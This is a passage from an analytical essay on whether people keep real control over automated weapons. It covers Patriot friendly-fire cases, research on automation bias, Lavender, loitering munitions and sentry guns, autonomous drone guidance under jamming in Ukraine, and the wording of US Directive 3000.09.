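Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or set it to fire automatically. The United States used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional investigation put the true figure below 9 percent. Bode and Watts think the publicised success encouraged the Army to use the automatic mode again when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

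#### The British Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system began tracking a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. (Some accounts date the Tornado's loss to 24 March.) According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them.

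The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The track met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they approved the launch, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

Several things had gone wrong. The criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, including some that Iraq was not known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on false alarms.

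The crew formally controlled the launch, but most of what they knew came from the machine they were supposed to check. Scharre reports that an Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

#### The American Hornet

After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 25 March, a Patriot radar still locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, believing that an enemy had targeted the plane, destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

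On 2 April, a crew's screen showed a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by interference between radars. The operator brought the system from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the system was still set to fire automatically, so this effectively gave it permission to fire. Scharre says the operator either did not know about the setting or had forgotten it in the heat of the moment.

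The system fired at the false track and hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor turned towards the plane. Scharre describes one Patriot battery firing, while Bode and Watts write that two Patriots shot down the plane.

No operator had approved an attack on an aircraft. The standby setting was supposed to keep a person in control, but it could do that only if the person understood exactly what "ready" would do.

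#### What changed afterwards

Patriot had fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. The Army responded with stricter human control, requiring Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force authority controlling the airspace before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent years studying Patriot for the Army, said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

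Accounts of later training differ. Scharre writes that the Army corrected the system's faults and that operators now practise for similar situations. Bode and Watts, citing Hawley, say that training became slightly longer but did not change substantially.

Scharre also argues that the crews prevented something worse, because they could stop the system once they realised it was making mistakes. That is a good argument for keeping a way to stop a weapon, but it gives little support to relying on approval alone, since an approval step did not save the Tornado. No one reported hacking or sabotage in either shooting. The Army tightened control because Patriot had misidentified friendly planes.

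### When a person is present but not in control

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has gradually become "meaningless" as people have moved from operating weapons to watching them. Several short-range systems in their catalogue take about six seconds from detection to firing. The operator can press an abort button in that time but can hardly investigate the target.

They set three conditions for meaningful control, apart from the ability to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around the weapon, and be able to question the machine's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions.

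Official statements can make human control sound stronger than it is. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. British military doctrine describes an automatic mode that can destroy incoming rockets within set limits. Both descriptions could be accurate if "authorise" means switching on the automatic mode, but a listener might have assumed a person approved each shot.

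Bode and Watts and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both want new international law on autonomous weapons, but Bode and Watts reach a harsher conclusion. In 2020 the campaign judged that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful control, because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a human override them. The campaign's view seems fairer to Phalanx, a gun that shoots only at objects speeding towards its own ship. Bode and Watts's criticism applies better to Patriot, whose radar can detect many friendly and civilian aircraft.

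People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system had correctly shown that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed the plane was a fighter diving towards them.

Lost communications contributed to another disaster. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iranian officials, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the request. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. The approval requirement was only a rule, so the crew could still launch when nobody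 answered.

#### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States respond to machine advice. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers.

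In a survey of the public, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. A short training course could therefore make an operator worse at checking a machine if it builds confidence faster than understanding. However, the public's survey answers may not apply to experienced crews.

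Holbrook and colleagues examined more extreme decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

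A 2025 medical trial suggests that training does not fully stop people from relying too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training on AI, advice from an AI chatbot on six cases. Doctors who received correct advice scored about 85 percent, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73 percent. The doctors had more time than a Patriot crew and were free to consult or ignore the chatbot.

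Organisations can encourage or discourage reliance on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis and finds that the Army tended to treat automatic operation as normal for Patriot, while the Navy put more emphasis on the crew's control of Aegis. The comparison is only suggestive, because ships and land batteries face different threats and the Aegis crew on the *Vincennes* also shot down an airliner by mistake. Still, it suggests that people can have different amounts of real control over similar technology.

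#### Lavender

The most serious recent allegation of superficial checking concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972* magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. According to the investigation, the main check was whether the target was a man, although the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

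The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military rules.

These accounts conflict about what the analysts did, and nobody outside the military has been able to examine the full records. If the officers' account is right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong, and confirming that a target was male would have caught few of these errors.

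Lavender did not guide weapons, and people still ordered and carried out the strikes. It is relevant to drones because operators could likewise approve attacks without looking for a reason to refuse, and an approval gate would prove only that they pressed a button.

### Weapons that search for targets

Weapons that search for a target resemble autonomous drones more than air defences do, and armed forces have been more reluctant to use them without supervision.

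#### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

In the 1980s the US Navy deployed a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly to an area of sea and search for a ship. It could travel more than 450 kilometres, which took about half an hour. A ship moving at 30 knots could go nearly 30 kilometres in that time, so by the time the missile arrived, its target might be gone and a different ship might be nearby.

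The Navy never fired the missile in combat and retired it in the 1990s. In *Army of None*, Scharre cites a former naval officer who recalled that crews did not want to launch such an expensive weapon without good information about the target's position, because they might waste it or hit the wrong ship.

The Navy later returned to the idea when it bought the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which SIPRI lists among the few guided missiles with some autonomy in selecting targets. It is unclear how much control its operators have after launch.

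#### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American loitering weapon that would have found and attacked targets by itself. Development began in 1990, and the program was cancelled in 2007. Germany's Taifun and Britain's BLADE, which also had fully autonomous modes, never got beyond development either.

SIPRI attributes these cancellations partly to technical problems and cost, but says the controversy over autonomous targeting was also important. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. It may have feared accidents, legal trouble, hacking or losing authority over the weapon, but the published explanation does not include the reason.

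#### Harpy and its successors

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which attacks without further approval once launched, did enter service, and Israel exported it to several countries.

Two later versions, Harop and Harpy NG, kept this autonomous mode and added a mode with a human in the loop. SIPRI found that operators seemed to use the autonomous mode only against air defences. For armoured vehicles and other valuable targets, an operator watched through the weapon's camera and could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly kept the operator in the loop when it used Harops against Armenian forces in April 2016. The six targets hit included a bus carrying volunteers.

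So Israel's designers added human control to a weapon that had worked without it, but kept the option to use the weapon without that control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some newer loitering munitions also appear able to use force without human approval, although people usually approve their attacks.

#### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone missile went through a similar change. The original version, which entered service in 2005, used radar to search an assigned area for armoured vehicles. After considering whether civilians or friendly troops might be there, a crew chose the area, the type of target and the missile's altitude, but nobody chose the individual vehicle after launch.

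This did not suit the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where British rules of engagement required a person to identify the target. In 2008 the Royal Air Force introduced a version that kept the radar mode but could also follow a laser beam pointed at a particular vehicle. SIPRI reports that the missile could recognise buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets, but even recognising tanks perfectly would not have helped much against insurgents in a pickup truck.

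The British went back to having a person choose the target because they needed to tell insurgents from civilians. To do this, they accepted a laser signal that smoke or dust could block.

### South Korea's sentry guns

South Korean companies have built two well-known sentry guns, which watch an area and can aim at people. Samsung's SGR-A1, completed in 2006 and since retired, could detect a person and recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. It then alerted its operators, who could speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decide whether to shoot. South Korea considered it for the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea, but the 1953 armistice bans such weapons there. Its army tested the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan.

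The Super aEgis II gun, which the South Korean company DODAAM completed in 2010, could originally carry out an entire attack by itself. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the command to fire. The gun can also fire under supervision or entirely alone, but the company says all its customers have chosen to require approval.

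This is one of the best examples of lasting human control, because the buyers asked for that control and used it although they had a choice. They had little reason not to, since a fixed gun at an air base can have a reliable cable to its operators and can usually keep watching an intruder while they decide. The password also protects against unauthorised use, but the change was reportedly made for fear of mistakes. The evidence comes mainly from the manufacturer, which has an interest in making the gun seem safe.

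### Which explanation fits

Armed forces might keep a human in the loop because software misidentifies targets, because lawyers or commanders require it, because officers want to retain authority, because full autonomy costs too much, or because they fear hacking. Any of these could explain why an air force cancelled an autonomous weapon. The cases are therefore weaker evidence for the security argument than their number suggests:

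| Weapon | What people kept or lost | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, and Aegis in automatic mode | Kept activation and abort, lost approval of each target | Too little time |
| Patriot after 2003 | Had to get approval from a higher authority | Misidentified aircraft |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Lost control after launch; the Navy retired it | Uncertain targets, cost |
| LOCAAS | Would have lost control after launch; cancelled | Cost, technical problems, desire for control |
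| Harop | Kept approval against vehicles, usually not against radars | None given |
| Brimstone | Regained the choice of individual target | Rules of engagement |
| Super aEgis II | Gained approval of each attack | Customers' fear of mistakes |

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that fear of hacking and fear of mistakes are equally likely to drive an army's decisions, and that either would lead the army to cancel an autonomous weapon nine times out of ten. A cancellation would not help the observer tell which fear was responsible, and neither would ten of them. The observer needs a case in which the two fears would lead to different decisions.

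Harop can attack with or without human approval, and any hidden flaw in its shared software would be present in both modes. Its users seem to have dropped the approval requirement for radars, which emit a distinctive signal, and kept it for vehicles, which are easier to confuse with civilian ones. This fits fear of misidentification much better than fear of hacking, which should make users want human approval for every target. Jamming is another possible explanation, since a link is hardest to maintain near enemy air defences, but in that case insecurity would be a reason to remove the human.

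Phalanx provides a similar comparison. At sea it can shoot at small boats as well as missiles, but the land version, Centurion, shoots only at incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. Fear of hacking seems unlikely to explain the restriction, because the two versions are closely related.

The timing of the Patriot changes also suggests that the Army was responding more to misidentification than to fear of interference. It tightened control straight after two misidentifications, by making crews depend more on communications with a higher authority. An army worried mainly about interference would have hesitated to add another link that an enemy could jam. Britain's decision to add a laser to Brimstone supports the same conclusion, because the missile had needed no outside signal and the change gave up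 some of that independence.

LOCAAS and Trophy are less useful as evidence because fear of mistakes, legal caution or fear of losing control to an enemy could each have led the Air Force to cancel LOCAAS, or Trophy's designers to make it shut down without a link. The retirement of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile counts slightly against the security explanation because the reported worries were about cost and finding the target.

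Fear of unauthorised use can lead armed forces to restrict a weapon, as it did with the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. But there is no well-documented case among these automated conventional weapons of an army keeping human approval mainly because it feared hacking.

That absence may partly reflect the age of the cases. Most of these weapons sat on a ship, a vehicle or a base with a crew nearby, or flew once without receiving updates over a network, so hacking was a smaller danger than it would be for thousands of drones with civilian computers and frequent software updates. An army might fear subversion of a drone fleet even though it never worried much about Phalanx.

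Secrecy also distorts the record. An army that found a serious flaw in an autonomous weapon would probably classify the discovery and give another reason for cancelling the weapon. It might also hide a weapon it decided to use. Suppose ten countries develop autonomous weapons, and five cancel them publicly while five field them in secret. If researchers find all the cancelled programmes but only one of the secret ones, they will report that five out of six countries kept humans in control, when the true figure is five out of ten.

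Cancelled programmes made up only 11 of the 381 systems in the SIPRI survey, so they do not dominate the public record. A larger gap in that record is how armies use weapons with several modes. A buyer can see that a sentry gun has an autonomous setting, but only its owner knows which setting is in use.

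## How jamming in Ukraine changes the human role

Most older automated weapons had a crew nearby, so an enemy could seldom cut the crew off from the weapon. In Ukraine, the pilot of an FPV drone sits kilometres away, and the enemy constantly attacks the radio link between them. If security problems keep humans in control of armed drones, they should do so here, and both armies have spent heavily on better links to keep pilots connected. But both have also let software control the last part of many flights and, in a few cases, choose the target, because jamming was already preventing pilots from making those decisions.

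### How many drones get through

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. In May 2023, RUSI reported that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Qubit repeats that figure without a date and attributes the losses mainly to jamming. The figure is from before Ukraine built FPV drones by the million, so it is a poor guide to later losses.

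Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 percent of the team's flights hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent if it included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference. Trench Art's *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (2025) quotes his complaint that the drones were "highly susceptible" to jamming and also could not fly in wind, rain, snow or fog.

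| Period | FPV drones that succeeded | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, good conditions | 40–60% | A press article that names no source |
| Mid-2024, heavy jamming | Below 20–30% | The same article |
| 2024 | 20–40% | Researchers working with Ukrainian units |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | 43% of flights | A former member of one team |
| Early 2025, steered by a pilot | 10–20% | Ukrainian officials, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers |
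| Early 2025, with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | The same officials and manufacturers |

CSIS collected the figures for early 2025 in dozens of interviews. If they are right, an army needs about seven piloted drones for each success but fewer than two autonomous ones. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $75. If the module raises the success rate from 15 to 75 percent, the drone cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to about $770.

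The real improvement may be smaller. Manufacturers benefit from a high number, and CSIS says Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. CSIS also says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits its percentages only if piloted drones succeed about 20 percent of the time.

Soldiers who use the technology are more cautious. In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians describe AI-enhanced weapons as brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is compatible with the CSIS figures, because software can do better than a pilot who has lost the video feed but worse than one who can still see. The insecure link is therefore the main reason the pilot can be replaced.

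Better guidance also can't prevent every loss. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites RUSI's estimate that around 10% of Ukrainian long-range drones sent against well-defended sites in Russia reach their targets. Guns and missiles shoot down many of those drones, and would shoot down autonomous ones just as easily.

### New frequencies and relays

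A jammer affects only the frequencies it transmits on, so the simplest response is to change the radio's frequency. Drone units did this, and their opponents built jammers that covered the new frequencies too. But when a jammer spreads the same power over a band ten times as wide, each channel receives only a tenth as much interference.

But the pilot's signal is weakest near the target, where the pilot most needs it. Both armies put jammers beside the things they most want to protect, such as command bunkers, artillery and tanks. As a drone flies towards one of these, it gets further from its pilot and closer to the jammer. It also descends, so hills or the curve of the Earth may block the signal. Qubit reports that some operators lost their video a few hundred metres before the target. These operators had controlled nearly the whole flight but couldn't see what the drone was about to hit.

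Relays can strengthen the signal by bringing a transmitter closer. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that in September 2025 Russia began using cheap Molniya-2 drones to carry smaller drones, extending their range beyond 25 kilometres. A Russian military blogger claimed that some carrier drones used Ukrainian SIM cards, which would mean that Ukraine's mobile network was connecting them to their pilots.

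When operators respond to jamming by changing frequency or using a relay, the pilot still chooses the target, steers the drone and can turn it away for as long as the signal lasts. If the signal fails, an ordinary FPV drone usually crashes or misses.

Both the pilots and their radios need protection. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes how Russian forces systematically search for Ukrainian drone pilots, then attack them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. Even attacks that don't kill the pilots can force them back from the front, so their drones can't reach as far behind Russian lines. Autonomy would not entirely remove this danger, because a crew would still have to launch the drones, but the crew could then leave immediately instead of staying to fly them.

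### Optical fibre

Russia began using drones controlled through optical fibre in the spring of 2024. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, including the ability to call off the attack.

Fibre-optic drones spread widely in Ukraine. The military received 374,000 of them in 2025, which would be about one in eight of the country's FPV drones that year, based on the Institute for the Study of War's figure of close to 3 million produced. Qubit calls fibre a dead end and wrongly says it never spread widely. It argues that the cable was expensive, reduced the weight of explosives a drone could carry and could lead the enemy back to the pilot. These drawbacks are real, and the price of fibre rose sharply in 2026.

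Russia also uses fibre-optic drones routinely. Watling lists them among the weapons Russian forces combined in their attacks in August 2025. Russian factories mass-produce them for elite drone units such as Rubikon, according to a Pulitzer Center article. The article also describes a Ukrainian engineer who works in a workshop for such drones.

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence from this war that an insecure link can lead armies to protect human control instead of giving it up. Both armies accepted a heavier drone with a shorter range so that the pilot could still see. But they did this to hit more targets, and neither is reported to have chosen fibre out of fear that software might attack its own side. An army that uses fibre to hit more targets has less reason to keep buying it once software can hit the same targets more cheaply.

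### Terminal guidance

The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* questioned early Ukrainian claims to have used terminal guidance. In its assessment, the drones in two videos were holding their course on autopilot after losing the signal, possibly with some automated guidance. A drone on that kind of autopilot could hit a parked car but would miss one that drove away.

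Later systems follow moving targets. A New York Times reporter watched a test of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a cursor over a moving car and released the controls, and the unarmed drone dived at the car. Just before impact, the pilot took over again and steered away. The test was easier than combat, with one slow car in daylight and no trees or power lines in the way. To take over again, the pilot needed a working link, which a jammer near a real target could have cut.

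Underdog's range grew from 400 metres to 2,000 by the summer of 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. The longer range lets the pilot choose a target before the jamming begins, but an ambulance or a group of civilians then has five times as long to move into the drone's path when no one can stop it.

#### Two strikes

The best-known example is a Ukrainian strike on an apparent tank, which Reuters reported in November 2025. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder 2025), the pilot, call sign Mex, says the 20-kilometre attack would have been impossible without the guidance system. The article explains that such drones keep flying towards a target after losing contact, but does not explicitly say that this one did. McAuliffe's account in Salon says it did.

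In another strike in 2025, a pilot called Lipa attacked a building near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary FPV drones. He used a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and a navigator compared the camera's picture with a map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down and hit an outside wall. Nobody knows whether it harmed any Russian soldiers.

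In both strikes a person chose the target. But Mex described software, trained to recognise cars and motorcycles, that can also correct the choice. If the pilot places the marker some distance from a car, the system adjusts to the car. That helps when one vehicle is in view, but if there are two, the software may decide which one the pilot meant.

#### How far it has spread

NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports that another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module called TFL-1 that guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. Mex's brigade, the 58th, has used TFL-1 since March 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI drone maker reveals game changing TFL-1 autonomous drone*. Russia has similar drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that in May 2025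 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, which attacks by itself after operators have chosen the target.

Ukraine also says that drones it used in its Spider Web operation against Russian air bases in June 2025 switched to AI when they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Cipher Brief notes that the operation still relied heavily on human direction. At about that time, the Institute for the Study of War thought that neither army was using AI drones at scale.

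That judgement is now out of date. Trench Art reports that AI targeting spread widely among Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's government described a further step, in which long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control near the end of the flight and analyse live video to identify military equipment. Software that does this is close to choosing the target, unless a person has already marked an object.

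### Swarm software

Swarmer's software lets the drones decide when to attack a target that a person has chosen. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* gives the most detailed description, of a crew with an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets the zone to search, looks at targets marked in video from a scout drone, and orders each strike. The software then works out when each bomber should act. The operator can abort the mission.

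A typical swarm has one scout drone, two bombers and a crew of three, or one person per drone. Swarmer had tested 25 drones together and was preparing to test 100, with software designed for up to 690. If three people could run 25 drones, each would be responsible for about eight.

Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, told The Cipher Brief that the necessary parts exist but nobody has yet combined them into a true swarm that can adapt to a changing battlefield. So the use of this software in combat shows that people can delegate coordination to it, but not that large swarms can fight without people.

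### Choosing a target within an area

#### Russia's V2U

McAuliffe reports that Russia fielded the V2U drone in early 2025. Its software can recognise objects, track them and select a target without an operator. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for running such software. Variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was involved.

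The missing equipment rules out human approval in flight but does not prove that the software chose a target every time.

#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The attack of 6 July 2026 is better documented because investigators could read the drone's code. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the drone's Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which follows the New York Times account.

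Specialists still disagree about how autonomous the drone was. According to The Insider, Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system killing civilians. But Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* adds that Bondar does not consider the Russian technology fully autonomous at every stage. McAuliffe considers the drone less autonomous than the V2U, because people chose the station and the software chose only the final aim point.

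The disagreement is partly about whether the target was the petrol station, which people chose, or one of the propane tanks, which the software chose. Either way, people had made all their decisions before launch.

#### Ukrainian drones

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, which seems impossible without a link. Officials either treated the drone as an exception or counted a decision made before launch as verification.

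The founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told the New York Times that it had trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. Trench Art describes Ukrainian drones that "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. That could mean that software picks each truck, or that it takes over when the operator's signal fails. The newsletter describes the second as the original idea behind Ukraine's AI drones.

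#### The Swedish trial

The Swedish test that Amir describes took place in January 2026, but news sites did not report it until September. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that a person pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds in total.

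Scaleout, which supplied the software, describes how such a ranking works in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), its account of a similar demonstration at Karlskoga. The drone scores each object on criteria that people set beforehand, including the object's type and the software's confidence level for it. It updates the ranking as it flies and can switch to a more valuable target without human approval.

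People therefore express their preferences as numbers. Suppose the score is a target's value multiplied by the software's confidence, and a commander values a radar vehicle at 10 and a truck at 5. The drone will then choose an object the software rates 60 percent likely to be a radar vehicle (a score of 6) over one it rates 90 percent likely to be a truck (4.5). A commander looking at both pictures might have refused to attack either.

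The standby pilot in the January test had a continuous connection to the drone. The drone's makers designed it to withstand jamming that could have cut this connection.

### Depending on Starlink

Satellite links can also keep a distant pilot in control, and both armies came to rely on Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Its terminals point at the sky, so they are harder to jam from the ground than an ordinary drone radio, but the service has other weaknesses.

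On 24 July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's own software, rather than an attack, interrupted Starlink around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and combat missions had to go ahead without video feeds. This was the kind of shared failure that people fear in autonomous fleets, but it disabled the link that human operators relied on.

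SpaceX's decisions about access have had similar effects. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery units had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Russian units obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries and began putting some on drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted the service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian users. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser, said Russian command had broken down and assaults had stopped in many places. Ukraine recaptured some territory later that month. The Institute for the Study of War thought the restriction had probably helped, though it was not the only cause.

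A fleet that relies on satellites to relay human approval can therefore lose contact with its supervisors because of a software fault, a company's rule or, as Ukraine's loss of Starshield in November suggested, a decision in Washington. Its owner can buy a second kind of link or let the drones continue without any link. The second option is much cheaper for drones that already have terminal guidance.

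### Where the human decision is now

| Response to jamming | Who chooses the individual target | Can a person stop the attack after radio jamming begins? |
|---|---|---|
| New frequencies or a relay | The pilot | Only if the signal gets through |
| Optical fibre | The pilot | Yes, until impact |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot | Not once the link fails |
| Swarmer's software | The operator | Only if the link holds |
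| Automatic choice within an area | Software | No, if the drone has no link |

The New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more common in Ukraine than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. NORDA's 50,000 modules would have equipped fewer than 2 percent of the FPV drones that Ukraine made that year, although dozens of other systems were in use. With the growing number of drones that have terminal guidance, humans now make the final decision seconds or minutes before impact instead of at the moment of impact. With the V2U and a few others, they make it before launch.

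A pilot with full control of a drone may still choose to attack civilians, so jamming-proof video would protect them only if the pilot wanted to avoid hitting them. FPV pilots can see what their drones are about to hit, yet the Institute for the Study of War notes that Russian pilots strike civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

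None of the published accounts of the V2U, the Zaporizhzhia drone, the Crimean strikes or the Swedish trial describes an enemy turning an autonomous drone against its owner. The known failures are simpler, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone's collision with a building. This is only weak evidence that such a takeover is unlikely, because few autonomous drones have flown and both armies would have reasons to hide an incident.

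Such incidents may also have been rare because armies have used these drones well behind the enemy's front line, in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea and against the supply trucks, where a wrong choice was unlikely to kill the owner's soldiers. This fits the prediction that autonomous fleets will stay limited in role, but fear of subversion may not be the reason, since targets far behind the front are also the hardest to reach with a pilot's radio signal.

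## What governments and rulers want from human control

Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets late in an attack, yet Ukraine has struck Crimea with drones that no operator could contact. Other governments also promise human control in loose terms. Whether the insecurity of autonomous fleets leads armed forces to keep humans in control depends on what their leaders want that control for. Most official policies protect a commander's power to decide when and where to use a weapon, which a commander can exercise without anyone approving individual attacks.

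### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The directive also doesn't promise to keep a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, and the new text doesn't use it either. People often misunderstand the directive on both points.

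The central rule in the Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. For example, an officer could study a valley, find no sign of civilians or friendly troops, and launch 50 drones to find and attack tanks there. The officer's decision to launch might satisfy the rule, even though no drone had detected a tank yet.

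American diplomats said in 2016 that the Pentagon's wording on human judgment was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the situation (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*).

The stricter part of the directive is its review process. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Supervised defences like Phalanx are exempt. So are weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, which would normally include a drone with terminal guidance. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

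The boundary is easy to blur. Under the directive, a person may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too broad to count. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has chosen the targets. An army could give up much control in cases like this without asking for a review.

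### How the directive treats interference

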